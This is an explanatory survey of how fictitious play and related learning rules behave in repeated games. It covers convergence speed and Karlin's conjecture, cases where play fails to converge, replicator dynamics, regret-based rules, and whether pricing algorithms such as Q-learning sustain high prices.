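The row player can never win with 1, so staying out strictly dominates it. Once the row player's 1 is eliminated, the column player can no longer win with 1, then the row player can no longer win with 2, and so on. After 2*n* rounds of elimination, both players stay out. Staying out yields 1 more than a number that cannot win and 2 less than a number that does, so 1 + *M*/*g* is 3 for every *n*.

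Suppose that both players start with 1 and again repeat their last choice when it ties for best. They then move to (2, 1), (2, 2), (3, 2), (3, 3) and so on, staying for 2, 4, 7 and 12 periods. Each stay lasts one period longer than the previous two combined, because the number that a player is about to abandon won 3 in every period of those two stays, and its replacement catches up by 3 per period. Staying out earns only 1 per period, too little for either player to choose it before the numbers run out.

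| Highest number | Elimination rounds | Period from which both stay out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 83 |
| 5 | 10 | 551 |
| 10 | 20 | 65,723 |
| 20 | 40 | 993,480,953 |

Each extra elimination round multiplies the wait by about 1.618, the golden ratio. Breaking ties differently shortens the stays but does not change this growth rate. The general bound also grows exponentially, but its factor of 3 per round makes it far too high here. For the game with 20 rounds, it gives 1.7 billion periods. *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (Wu, Xu and Yao, 2021) proves that many no-regret algorithms, a different family of learning rules, also take exponentially long to eliminate dominated strategies.

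### Karlin's conjecture

Most research on the speed of fictitious play concerns zero-sum games and measures convergence in payoffs rather than strategies. The usual measure is the duality gap, which is the highest payoff the row player could get against the column player's observed frequencies, minus the payoff the row player would get if the column player best responded to the row player's observed frequencies. The gap is zero exactly when the frequencies form an equilibrium.

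In 1958 Shapiro derived an upper bound on this gap from Robinson's convergence proof. In a game with *m* rows and *n* columns, the gap shrinks at least as fast as one over the (*m* + *n* − 2)th root of *t*. For a 10×10 game that is the 18th root, so halving the bound takes 2¹⁸, or 262,144, times as many periods. The bound also contains a constant factor of 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ times the largest payoff. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is 1/√*t* in every zero-sum game. At that rate, halving the gap would take only four times as many periods. No faster rate can hold for all zero-sum games, because the gap shrinks no faster than 1/√*t* in matching pennies.

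In dominance-solvable zero-sum games, the rate is better than Karlin's. Suppose that both players choose only the solution after period *T*, and let *v* be the row player's payoff there. No row pays more than *v* against the solution column, and the other columns make up at most *T*/*t* of the record. The row player's best payoff against that record therefore exceeds *v* by at most *T*/*t* times the difference between the largest payoff and *v*. The same reasoning applies to the column player. Adding the two gives

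duality gap ≤ (*T*/*t*) × (largest payoff − smallest payoff),

so the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/*t*. Any counterexample to Karlin's conjecture must be a game that elimination does not solve.

This does not contradict the long delay in the 3×3 game of Brandt and colleagues. In that game, each player's best total after *t* periods is 1, so the duality gap is 2/*t* even while both are choosing the wrong strategy. After 1,000 periods the gap is only 0.002, although with *k* = 30 neither player will choose a3 for another billion periods. Daskalakis and Pan (2014) note more generally, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, that payoffs can converge quickly even if equilibrium strategies take exponentially long to appear. In such cases, fictitious play is a good way to calculate the value of the game, although it predicts the players' choices poorly.

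### Counterexamples with and without ties

Daskalakis and Pan distinguish a strong form of the conjecture, which allows any tie-breaking, from a weak form, in which players break ties by a consistent rule or at random. They disprove the strong form with a game in which the column player pays the row player 1 if both choose the same strategy out of *n*, and nothing otherwise. With suitably chosen tie-breaking, the gap shrinks only like one over the *n*th root of *t*. Their proof nests a slow sequence of play for *n* − 1 strategies inside the game with *n* strategies, and repeats it each time the row player's counts become equal again.

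That example depends on how players break ties. In *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) proved that if players always break ties in a fixed order, Karlin's rate holds for this game and for others in which payoffs are nonzero only when the players' choices match.

Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, later disproved the weak form of Karlin's conjecture with a 10×10 game in which the gap shrinks like 1/∛*t* and no ties occur after the first period. The game combines three copies of rock-paper-scissors. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with ties broken in a fixed order, players repeat the same choice for 1 period, then 3, then 5, and so on. After *m* such runs, *m*² periods have passed and the best total has grown only to about 2*m*/3, which gives Karlin's rate. In Wang's game, play stays in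 one copy for a long stretch before moving to the next. The payoffs between copies undo much of the progress, so each stretch raises the best total almost as if the players had just started.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, showed that this slowdown has no limit. For every whole number *k* from 2 upwards, they built a zero-sum game with (*k* + 1)² − 5 strategies per player in which the gap shrinks like one over the *k*th root of *t*. Halving the gap takes 16 times as many periods with 20 strategies (*k* = 4), and 256 times as many with 76 (*k* = 8). After a prescribed first choice, each player always has exactly one best response. Each game contains the previous one unchanged and adds one strategy that ends each slow run and others that restore the relative totals so that another run can begin. A computer-checked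 proof in Lean confirms the result.

Therefore, no single negative power of *t* bounds the gap in all zero-sum games, even those without ties. But fictitious play still converges faster in the new examples than Robinson's bound guarantees. With *n* strategies for each player, the gap shrinks roughly as *t*^(−1/√*n*) in these examples, compared with roughly *t*^(−1/(2*n*)) in the bound. Abernethy and colleagues leave open whether convergence can be nearly as slow as the bound allows in games without ties, and which properties of a game guarantee Karlin's rate.

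Convergence is slow partly because players move in whole steps. Harris proved in 1998 that in zero-sum games the gap shrinks like 1/*t* in continuous time, where players adjust their frequencies constantly. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) recount in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* that Harris believed the ordinary version would have the same rate, but moving in steps turned out to slow it down.

These are all worst cases, and games with random payoffs seem to be easier. Daskalakis and Pan's preliminary simulations of zero-sum games with random payoffs and random tie-breaking suggested convergence at Karlin's rate. Brandt and colleagues cite work by Conitzer showing that in random games fictitious play typically finds a good approximate equilibrium after relatively few periods. They compare fictitious play to the simplex method for linear programs, which works very well in practice but takes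 exponential time in the worst case.

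## What does fictitious play do in games that elimination does not solve?

Dominance solvability guarantees that fictitious play converges, but play also converges in many games that elimination cannot solve. One example is the version of matching pennies described earlier, in which the stake is 2 and a player who stays out alone collects 1 from the other. If the players start at (Heads, Heads) and repeat their last choice when it ties for best, they reach the only equilibrium, (Out, Out), in period 8 and stay there. In other games, the frequencies of the players' choices approach a mixed equilibrium while the choices keep changing, and in some games the frequencies don't converge either.

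### Zero-sum and potential games

Robinson proved that in zero-sum games the frequencies always approach the set of equilibria. The reason is easiest to see in continuous time. If the row player is currently earning *a*, the column player is earning −*a*. Each player's highest running total grows at the rate that player is earning, so the sum of the two totals stays constant. Dividing this sum by the time elapsed gives the duality gap, which therefore shrinks to zero. *Continuous fictitious play in zero-sum games* derives this result from the work of Monderer and colleagues on expected and average payoffs. In ordinary fictitious play, a player notices that another strategy has become better only after the period ends, so the sum can rise a little at each switch. Robinson's theorem implies that the total of these increases grows more slowly than the number of periods.

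In 1996, Monderer and Shapley proved that fictitious play converges in potential games. In such a game, each player's payoff is the sum of a common function, called the potential, and a term that the player's own choice does not affect. The players therefore choose as they would if the potential were their payoff.

Let *P* be the expected potential if both players drew their strategies at random from the current frequencies. Each period moves the frequencies slightly towards best responses. This raises *P* by about 1/*t* times the amount the players could gain by deviating, with an error of order 1/*t*² because both players' frequencies change at once. The errors have a finite sum, but the sum of 1/*t* is infinite. If the possible gains stayed above some fixed positive level, *P* would grow without limit, which is impossible in a finite game. The gains also cannot keep returning to that level,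 because the frequencies change so slowly that each return would last long enough to raise *P* by at least a fixed amount. The gains must therefore shrink to zero, so the frequencies approach equilibrium.

Convergence of this kind may not help the players. Suppose that two people choose between North and South, and each gets 1 if they choose the same place and 0 otherwise. If they start at (North, South) and again repeat their last choice when it ties for best, they then play (South, North) twice, (North, South) twice, and so on. The frequencies approach the mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses each place with probability 1/2 and earns 1/2 on average. But the players never choose the same place in the same period, so they always earn 0.

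### Updating in turn

This failure to meet cannot happen in Brown's original version of fictitious play, where the players update in turn. If the row player goes first and starts with North, the column player sees this and also chooses North, so they meet in every period.

In a strict game, updating in turn also makes play follow the arrows of the preference graph. Berger proves this by comparing the record before and after one observation. Suppose that the row player switches from *i* to *k* after the column player chooses *j*. Before that choice, *i* was at least as good as *k* against the record, and now *k* is at least as good as *i*. Only the observation of *j* changed the comparison, so *k* must do better than *i* against *j*, and the graph has an arrow from (*i*, *j*) to (*k*, *j*). The column player now sees *k*, and by the same reasoning switches from *j* to *l* only if there is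 an arrow from (*k*, *j*) to (*k*, *l*). Play thus follows at most two arrows in each period.

If the graph has no cycles, fictitious play converges. There are finitely many profiles, so players who kept switching forever would eventually return to one they had left, and the arrows they followed would form a cycle. The players must therefore stop switching, and the profile they repeat from then on is a pure equilibrium.

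A strict game has no cycles exactly when it has an ordinal potential, which is a function that rises whenever a player gains by switching alone and falls whenever the player loses. If there are no cycles, we can construct this function by numbering the profiles so that any switch that benefits the player making it leads to a higher number. Unlike an ordinary potential, an ordinal potential need not match the size of the gain.

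The proof does not apply directly to the modern version, in which both players may switch at once. When both switch, the row player moves to a better reply to *j* and the column player to a better reply to *i*, but neither has seen the other's new choice. In the example above, they jump from (North, South) to (South, North), although no path of arrows connects the two.

*Two More Classes of Games with the Fictitious Play Property* (Berger, 2004) avoids this difficulty by using continuous time. Players who switch at the same moment must both be indifferent at that moment, and each new strategy must still be best immediately afterwards. Each new strategy is therefore also better than the old one against the opponent's new choice, so a path of arrows connects the two profiles. For the modern discrete-time version, Berger conjectured convergence in all but exceptional cases.

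Dominance-solvable games need a different proof because their graphs can have cycles. The 2×3 game from the first section, for example, has a Matching Pennies cycle. Fictitious play cannot follow this cycle because it passes through R, which nobody chooses after period 1. The class of dominance-solvable games and the class of games without cycles overlap, but neither contains the other, since the game with North and South has no cycles but elimination cannot start there.

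### Quasi-supermodular games and games with two rows

A game is quasi-supermodular if, whenever a player does better with a higher strategy than a lower one against some choice by the opponent, the same is true against every higher choice. This condition restricts only the signs of the payoff differences, whereas supermodularity restricts their size, so the preference graph is enough to check whether a game meets it.

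Berger checked the possible orderings for small strict games of this kind. If one player has three strategies, or both have four, the graph has no cycles and fictitious play converges in continuous time. The method fails for larger games. Berger gives a 4×5 example whose graph has a cycle of nine arrows, though this does not prove that fictitious play fails to converge there.

Fictitious play does converge in larger quasi-supermodular games that also have diminishing returns, meaning that each further step up adds less to a player's payoff than the one before. At most two strategies can then tie for best, and they must be neighbours, so players move only one step at a time. Berger proves that such steps cannot form a cycle in a strict quasi-supermodular game.

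Berger (2003) proved in *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games* that continuous-time fictitious play also converges if one player has only two strategies and the game is strict. However many columns such a game has, both players' best responses depend on only two numbers, the frequency of the first row and that row's average payoff advantage over the second against the column player's past play. Play therefore traces a path in a plane, and a path that never settled would have to approach a closed loop. But each number moves towards a target that depends only on the other number, at a speed proportional to its distance from the target. This motion shrinks every area in the plane at the same rate. The area inside a closed loop would have to stay the same size, so no such loop exists.

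The restriction to strict games matters because Monderer and Sela found a 2×2 game with ties in which fictitious play can fail to converge. Dominance-solvable games don't need this restriction, since tie-breaking cannot change what play converges to.

In a 3×3 game, the best responses depend on four numbers, compared with two in a 2×2 game, and a loop in four dimensions does not enclose a region as a loop in a plane does. Convergence then requires further conditions. Wu, Mu and Yang (2024), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play Algorithm in Repeated Games*, prove convergence for a class of 3×3 games in which neither player has a mixed strategy that would make the opponent indifferent among all three strategies. In Shapley's counterexample, both players have such a strategy.

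### Shapley's cycle

Shapley described a class of 3×3 games in which the frequencies do not converge. These payoffs give one of them:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **C** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The row player's best replies to X, Y and Z are A, B and C respectively, and the column player's best replies to A, B and C are Y, Z and X. At every profile at least one player wants to switch, so there is no pure equilibrium. In the only mixed equilibrium, both players choose each strategy with probability 1/3.

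Suppose that the players start at (A, X) and repeat their last choice when it ties for best. They then go round six profiles:

| Profile | Periods | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
| (A, X) | 1 | 1 |
| (A, Y) | 2–4 | 3 |
| (B, Y) | 5–13 | 9 |
| (B, Z) | 14–37 | 24 |
| (C, Z) | 38–100 | 63 |
| (C, X) | 101–262 | 162 |
| (A, X) | 263–676 | 414 |
| (A, Y) | 677–1,732 | 1,056 |

The runs get longer because the current strategy gains a large lead before that lead starts to shrink. At (B, Y), B earns 2 per period and C would earn nothing, so B's lead over C grows by 2 per period. After the column player switches to Z, B earns 1 and C would earn 2, so the lead shrinks by 1 per period. The run at (B, Z) must therefore last at least twice as long as the run at (B, Y). It lasts longer still because B was already ahead of C when the players arrived at (B, Y).

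Eventually, each run is about 2.55 times as long as the one before, so the latest run always makes up about 61% of the record when it ends. The frequency of A therefore never settles at 1/3. It rises to about 85% by the end of each run at (A, Y), then falls to about 2% before the row player returns to A. The players' combined payoff is 3 per period on the cycle, compared with an expected 2 in the mixed equilibrium.

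### Why the ordering is enough

The cycle does not depend on the numbers 0, 1 and 2. At (A, X), the row player is already playing the best reply to X, so has no reason to switch. The column player can switch only to a strategy that does better against A. Y does better than X and Z does worse, so the players can only move to (A, Y). The same reasoning determines every other step, and the players cannot stop because none of the six profiles is an equilibrium.

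Different payoffs change how fast the runs grow but cannot stop them from growing. Against each column, the row player has a high, a middle and a low payoff. In each period at (B, Y), B gains on C by the difference between the high and low payoffs against Y. In each period at (B, Z), C gains back only the difference between the high and middle payoffs against Z. The run at (B, Z) therefore lasts at least r times as long as the run at (B, Y), where r is the first difference divided by the second.

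If the payoffs against Y and Z have very different scales, this ratio may be below 1. But the row player makes three such switches on each trip round the cycle, and the product of the three ratios is above 1 because each column contributes its high-low difference to the numerator and its smaller high-middle difference to the denominator. The same holds for the column player. Each run is therefore longer than the run at the same profile on the previous trip by at least a fixed factor, so some runs always take up a substantial share of the record and keep the frequencies moving.

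The frequencies can still converge if the players start outside the cycle and switch strategies simultaneously. From (A, Z), where both get 0, they move to (C, Y) and then to (B, X), where both also get 0. After these three periods, every strategy has the same total. With the tie-breaking rule used above, the players keep using these three profiles equally often, so each strategy's frequency approaches 1/3. This depends on exact ties, and if the players instead break the first tie by choosing A and X, they enter the cycle.

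Biggar and Shames describe a similar game that Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players sit in a circle. Each chooses heads or tails and wants to differ from the player on their left. Fictitious play again follows a cycle of six profiles, leaving out the two in which all three players make the same choice. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer later showed that this happens for a wide range of payoffs.

When play cycles through four profiles, as in matching pennies, the choices keep changing but the frequencies converge. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* shows that, in general, play cannot converge in a regular cycle to an equilibrium in which both players mix more than two strategies. Play may also never settle into a regular cycle. Berger mentions a 3×3 game, constructed by Cowan in 1992, in which fictitious play is chaotic.

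### Best responses that the players never reach

Shapley's game has no pure equilibrium, but Foster and Young (1996) show in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* that fictitious play can also fail to converge in games with many pure equilibria. In their coordination games, both players have the same list of strategies, and every profile in which they match is a strict equilibrium. From any other profile, either player can reach an equilibrium in one step by matching the other, which is the best response.

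The best-response graph includes only the arrows of the preference graph that lead to best responses. In a coordination game, every arrow in the best-response graph leads directly to an equilibrium, so the graph has no cycles, but fictitious play can still cycle.

In Foster and Young's first example, two groups of academics choose among three doctrines, each with two versions. A group gets 24 for matching the other group exactly and 6 for choosing the other version of the same doctrine. The doctrines form a circle, and a group gets 18 for choosing the doctrine after the other group's and 0 for choosing the one before it. Two extra strategies, which the groups use only in the first two periods, give them opposite preferences between versions.

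The groups then alternate between the two versions of the first doctrine without ever matching. Against this history of play, either version of that doctrine earns 15 on average and either version of the next earns 18. Both groups eventually switch to the next doctrine, but again to different versions. These disputes last 2, 14, 74 and 374 periods, with each later one about five times as long as the one before. The groups earn 6 per period when they could earn 24. The example is fragile because a single accidental match would end the disputes forever.

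A second example does not depend on such a delicate pattern. Two riders choose places on a merry-go-round with seven pairs of horses. If they ride side by side, each gets 6. If they are on opposite sides, the rider who has to turn less to see the other gets 5 and the other gets 4. Suppose the riders are in places 1 and 4, so the second rider gets 4. The second rider then moves to place 5 and gets 5, leaving the first with 4. The first rider then moves to place 2, and they continue round the circle in this way.

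Each move raises the rider's payoff from 4 to 5, although joining the other rider would give 6. The rider does not join because, under fictitious play, each rider responds to the other's whole record. Joining would give 0 against the place just behind the other rider's current one, where the other rider has also spent a long time. Foster and Young add two starting strategies that lead into the chase. The first few runs last 8, 14, 23, 54 and 78 periods, and later ones are each about 1.6 times as long as the one before. Foster and Young prove that a chase can go on forever for any odd number of places from seven upwards.

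The chase is a cycle of 14 profiles in the preference graph, but none of its arrows is in the best-response graph. In the game with the option to stay out, by contrast, the four profiles in which both players choose Heads or Tails form a cycle in the best-response graph. No best response leads out of this cycle, because the loser, who gets −2, would get 2 by switching to the other side of the coin but only 1 by staying out. Fictitious play still leaves the cycle and reaches (Out, Out).

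Biggar and Shames conclude from examples like these that the preference graph is the better guide to fictitious play, even though the rule is based on best responses. Players respond to the record of the opponent's past play, not just the latest choice, so a switch must be an improvement against that latest choice but need not be the best reply to it.

Dominance-solvable games also have a path of best responses from every profile to an equilibrium, so that property cannot explain why fictitious play converges in them. They differ from the merry-go-round game because elimination rules out strategies whatever players believe about the remaining ones. In the merry-go-round game, no place is dominated, and a long enough record of past play can make any place the best choice.

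### Approaching a set without settling

The set of equilibria that the frequencies approach in a zero-sum game may contain more than one point. Moon gives this example, with payments from the column player to the row player:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

If the row player chooses T with probability *p*, the column player loses an average of *p* with L and 1 − *p* with C, and always loses 1/4 with R. R is therefore a best response whenever *p* is between 1/4 and 3/4. In equilibrium the column player always chooses R, and the row player may use any *p* in that range.

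Under fictitious play, the frequency of T keeps crossing the range without settling. While it is inside the range, the column player chooses R, which adds the same amount to the totals of T and B. Whichever row was ahead stays ahead, so the row player keeps choosing it and the frequency moves towards one end. Once the frequency passes that end, the column player switches to L or C, which favours the other row. The row player eventually switches too, and the frequency starts back across the range.

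If the players start at (T, R) and repeat their last choice when it is tied for best, the frequency of T falls to 17% in period 12, rises to 78% in period 45, and falls to 24% in period 145. Later swings take longer because crossing the range always triples the number of periods played.

The frequency of T cannot settle at an end of the range either. If it stayed close to 3/4, the column player would choose only R and C from some period on. R does not change the difference between the rows' totals, and each choice of C shifts it in favour of B. T's total would eventually stay below B's, so the row player could not keep choosing T three-quarters of the time.

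Moon proves that no tie-breaking rule can produce convergence to a single point in a class of zero-sum games without strictly dominated strategies. In these games, one player's equilibrium strategies fill a region of positive size within the set of that player's mixed strategies, and each of them uses every pure strategy. The result also requires that player's initial frequencies to lie outside the region, which they do if the player starts with no beliefs. If they started inside it, the rows could stay tied forever, and a tie-breaking rule could hold the frequencies in place.

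If a game has strictly dominated strategies, Moon first removes them by iterated elimination. Players in fictitious play stop using these strategies after finitely many periods, and from then on the strategies affect only the totals with which the smaller game begins.

Players therefore cannot rely on their own frequencies settling as a sign that they have learned an equilibrium. In Moon's games the frequencies never settle, even though they approach the equilibrium set. In a dominance-solvable game the equilibrium set is a single profile, and the players eventually stop switching strategies.

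## Which other learning rules reach the same solution?

Fictitious play requires players to watch each other's choices and work out best responses, but many rules reach the solution without either. The essential requirement is only that a player eventually gives up any strategy that does worse than another against everything the opponents still do. Some rules meet it even when players see only their own payoffs, while some popular ones do not. Under most of the rules below, players sometimes choose strategies that are not best responses to any belief about recent play, so these rules fall outside Milgrom and Roberts's definition of adaptive learning.

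### Strategies that grow with their payoffs

Replicator dynamics describe a large population in which each member always uses the same strategy, and strategies that earn more than average spread. If *x*ᵢ is the share of the population using strategy *i*, *U*ᵢ is that strategy's current payoff and *Ū* is the population's average payoff, then

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*U*ᵢ − *Ū*).

A two-player game has one population for each player, and members of each meet random members of the other. The members don't form beliefs or compare strategies.

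The average payoff cancels out of the ratio *x*ᵢ/*x*ⱼ, so the ratio's logarithm grows at the rate *U*ᵢ − *U*ⱼ. In the 2×3 game from the first section, C's payoff is always 1 higher than R's. The ratio of R's share to C's therefore shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time, and after ten units it is about 1/22,000 of its initial value. T grows relative to B whenever the share of R is below 1/3, and C grows relative to L whenever the share of B is below 1/2. These are the same thresholds as in fictitious play, applied to current shares instead of the record of past choices. If every strategy is present at the start, R dies out first, then B, then L.

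Replicator dynamics also remove strategies that only a mixture dominates. In the 3×2 game that introduced mixed dominance, tossing a coin between T and B always pays 1/2 more than M. The quantity

½ ln *x*(T) + ½ ln *x*(B) − ln *x*(M)

therefore grows at the rate 1/2. Shares cannot exceed 1, so the first two terms cannot be positive, and the quantity can grow forever only if M's share falls to zero.

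*Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (Viossat, 2018) examines which related rules have this property. Suppose that a strategy's growth depends on *f*(*U*ᵢ) instead of *U*ᵢ. If *f* is increasing, every strategy that another pure strategy dominates dies out. To guarantee the same for strategies dominated only by a mixture, *f* must also be convex, meaning that its graph is straight or curves upwards. The square root is not convex. If an outside opponent alternates between long, equal stretches of L and R, the square roots of the payoffs from T and B average 0.87, while the square root of M's payoff is always 1, so M takes over the population.

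In that example the opponent's behaviour is arranged in advance, but Hofbauer and Weibull showed in 1996 that a population can produce such swings by itself. Their game adds a fourth strategy to a version of rock-paper-scissors. An even mixture of the first three strictly dominates the fourth, but the fourth still survives from many starting points if *f* is not convex.

Viossat extends the positive results to iterated elimination, one round at a time. Any increasing *f* leads to the solution of a purely dominance-solvable game, and any increasing, convex *f* leads to the solution of a dominance-solvable game.

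Discrete time steps can also matter. In a common discrete version of replicator dynamics, each strategy's share grows in proportion to *F* + *U*ᵢ, where *F* is a constant background growth. Over one period of L and one of R, the growth factors for T and B each multiply to (*F* + 3)*F*, while those for M multiply to (*F* + 1)². With *F* = 1/2, the products are 1.75 and 2.25, so M outgrows the strategies whose mixture dominates it. With *F* = 2, they are 10 and 9, so M declines relative to T and B. Compounding favours steady payoffs, but less so when background growth is larger. If shares instead grow in proportion to e raised to the payoff, the products depend only on the sum of the payoffs, and this effect disappears.

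### Rules that help rare strategies

Under replicator dynamics, a strategy that nobody uses stays unused. Other rules let people discover an unused best response. Hofbauer and Sandholm showed in 2011 that under a large class of these rules, a strategy can survive even if another pure strategy strictly dominates it.

As Viossat explains, these rules make an unused best response grow at every state except a Nash equilibrium. They also respond smoothly to small changes, so a rare strategy that is almost a best response gets nearly the same boost. If a strategy is only slightly worse than the one that dominates it, the advantage of being rare can outweigh the difference in payoffs. The boost disappears at an equilibrium, so a dominated strategy can survive this way only if play doesn't settle at one.

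If people in a population switch only to exact best responses, the share playing any other strategy shrinks exponentially, so iteratively dominated pure strategies die out.

### External regret and swap regret

Computer scientists usually judge a learning rule by its regret, which compares what a player earned with what they could have earned against the same choices by the other players. External regret is the highest total that any one strategy would have earned if used in every period, minus the player's actual total. Swap regret is the most the player could have gained by choosing a replacement for each strategy and playing it every time they had used that strategy.

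In the ten periods of fictitious play that started at (B, R), the column player earned 11 but would have earned 16 by always playing C, so the external regret is 5. The column player could have gained 3 by replacing R with L and 4 by replacing L with C, so the swap regret is 7.

A no-regret rule makes the average regret per period fall to zero or below, whatever the opponents do. One example is multiplicative weights, which chooses each strategy with probability proportional to e^(*η* × total), where *η* is the learning rate and the total is what the strategy would have earned so far.

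If no player has swap regret in the long run, the frequencies of their joint choices approach the set of correlated equilibria. The solution of a dominance-solvable game is its only correlated equilibrium, so the frequencies converge to it. If the players only avoid external regret, the frequencies approach the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player could gain by committing in advance to a single strategy. Coarse correlated equilibria can include dominated strategies.

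### High prices without external regret

*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) constructs such a case for two firms that set prices. The firms have no costs, and a firm that charges *p* while its rival charges *p*′ sells 1/(1 + e^(*p* − *p*′)) units. Total sales are always 1, so firms that charge the same price each sell half a unit. In equilibrium, each firm charges 2 and earns 1. If prices go from 0.1 to 21 in steps of 0.1, elimination leaves only 2 and 2.1.

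The construction can sustain arbitrarily high prices. For example, suppose both firms charge 3 in seven periods out of eight and 21 in the eighth. Each earns 1.5 in each of the first seven periods and 10.5 in the eighth, an average of about 2.63. The best fixed price against this rival is about 18.2, which earns 17.2 in the eighth period and almost nothing in the others, an average of 2.14. So neither firm has any external regret, although elimination removes both prices they charge.

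A learning rule could follow this schedule as long as the rival does, and switch permanently to multiplicative weights if the rival deviates. It would then have no external regret in the long run against any opponent. The rule is designed to keep prices high, so the example shows that low external regret is compatible with high prices, without suggesting that ordinary no-regret rules produce them.

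Swap regret does detect the problem. The firm would gain 6.7 each time it replaced a price of 21 with 18.2, and about 0.06 each time it replaced 3 with 2.6, but no single fixed price would achieve both gains.

### Domination-avoiding learners

Nisan and Zerah define a property that excludes such schedules. A strategy *a* is *δ*-empirically dominated after *t* periods if some other strategy would have earned strictly more than *a* in all but at most *δt* of those periods. A learner is domination-avoiding if, for every *ε* > 0, there is some *δ* > 0 such that the expected share of periods in which the learner chooses a *δ*-empirically dominated strategy is eventually at most *ε*, whatever the opponents do.

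In the pricing example, a price of 18.2 earns more than a price of 21 in every period, whether the rival charges 3 or 21. A domination-avoiding learner would therefore stop charging 21. Once both firms charge only 3, a price of 2.6 earns more in almost every new period, so both firms would abandon 3 as well.

Nisan and Zerah prove that if every player in a finite game is domination-avoiding, the share of periods in which anyone chooses a strategy removable by iterated pure dominance falls to zero. Suppose instead that a player keeps choosing *a* in a positive share of periods, although *a*′ does better against every combination of strategies that the opponents keep using. Then *a* can match or beat *a*′ only when some opponent chooses a strategy whose frequency is falling to zero. For any *δ*, *a* therefore almost certainly becomes and stays *δ*-empirically dominated, so a domination-avoiding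 learner must choose it in a share of periods that falls to zero, which contradicts the assumption. Repeating this argument for each round of elimination proves the theorem.

Besides fictitious play, the theorem covers several other families of learning rules:

- mean-based rules, which rarely choose strategies with a low average payoff;
- multiplicative weights with a learning rate that falls over time;
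- every rule with no swap regret;
- rules that run a separate copy of a domination-avoiding learner for each of finitely many situations, such as each pair of prices in the previous period.

For fictitious play, this follows from the threshold argument. Payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *c* is the smallest difference between unequal payoffs. If *a*′ beats *a* in all but a share *δ* of the periods, and *δ* is below *c*/(1 + *c*), then *a* is not a best response.

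Multiplicative weights with a falling learning rate need a stricter threshold because early observations count more. Let the weight of period *t* be 1/√*t*. The weights of the first *T* periods add up to about 2√*T*, and those of the first *δT* periods add up to about 2√(*δT*). In the worst case for *a*′, all the periods in which it fails to beat *a* come first. Its weighted lead after *T* periods is then still at least about

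2√*T* × [*c* − (1 + *c*)√*δ*].

If √*δ* is below *c*/(1 + *c*), this lead grows without limit and the probability of choosing *a* falls to zero. With *c* = 1/3, *δ* must be below 1/16, compared with 1/4 for fictitious play.

This rule is not mean-based. It gives the first quarter of the periods as much total weight as the other three quarters combined, so it still favours a strategy that led by 1 per period in the first quarter and has trailed by 0.9 per period since, although that strategy's average payoff is much lower.

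Rules with no swap regret reach the same solution for a simpler reason. If a player kept choosing *a* in a positive share of periods while *a*′ almost always did better, the player would have swap regret, because replacing *a* with *a*′ would have raised the average payoff per period by a positive amount.

### Mixed dominance and average payoffs

The theorem covers only pure dominance and would be false for mixed dominance. In the 3×2 game that only mixed dominance solves, suppose the players repeat (M, L), (M, R), (T, L) and (B, R). For both players, each strategy does better than each of that player's other strategies in exactly half of these periods. If the players switched to fictitious play whenever a strategy in the cycle had done worse than another in 90% of the periods, they would be domination-avoiding but could still follow the cycle forever. The row player would then choose M half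 the time, although elimination removes it.

Over the cycle, M averages 1 while T and B would average 1.5 each, a difference that these pairwise comparisons miss. A mean-based learner must respond to it. If the average payoff that a strategy would have earned is more than *γ*(*t*) below another's, the learner chooses that strategy with probability at most *γ*(*t*), where *γ*(*t*) falls to zero over time. Fictitious play is mean-based because it never chooses a strategy with a lower average than another.

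*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024) proves that if all players in a finite game are mean-based, the probability that they choose strategies in the surviving set approaches 1, even when strategies dominated by mixed strategies are also eliminated. In a dominance-solvable game, they therefore reach the solution. The result also holds when payoffs include random noise and players join at different times. It does not cover every domination-avoiding learner. In particular, it excludes all no-swap-regret rules, because none of them is mean-based.

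When everyone learns, independent learners who observe only their own payoffs can discover later rounds of elimination as well as the first. In the 2×3 game, once the column player stops choosing R, T gives the row player a higher payoff than B. A row player who keeps trying both will notice this without knowing why the column player stopped choosing R. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) is therefore too pessimistic in stating that such learners can discover only the first round, on the grounds that later rounds depend on the opponent's incentives.

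### Q-learning and pricing algorithms

Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state, counting the immediate payoff and the discounted payoffs expected afterwards. Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated two Q-learning sellers that set prices repeatedly, with the previous period's prices as the state. The sellers usually ended up charging high prices and earning about 70% of the extra profit they could have earned as a monopoly.

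Nisan and Zerah attribute these prices to foresight. A Q-learner may learn that cutting its price leads to a state in which both sellers charge less from then on. It can then keep choosing a high price even if a lower one would earn more immediately in almost every period. Memory of last period's prices alone would not put the sellers outside the domination-avoiding class, since the theorem allows a separate learner for each situation.

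They also simulated two standard no-regret rules in the same market, multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader. The latter adds random noise to each strategy's total payoff and chooses the strategy with the highest result. Each seller had a unit cost of 1 and could choose from 15 prices, and each simulation ran for a million periods. The equilibrium price in this market is about 1.47, and two sellers acting as a monopoly would charge about 1.92. In typical runs, both no-regret rules converged to the competitive equilibrium, while Q-learning maintained higher prices. The theory predicts this convergence for the two no-regret rules because elimination removes every price more than two grid steps from the equilibrium.

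Foresight may not fully explain high prices. Bichler and colleagues cite work by Lambin (2024) showing that high prices can emerge even when Q-learning has no states, so that a price cannot affect which state comes next. They also cite a study in which Q-learning sellers who explored enough did not keep prices high.

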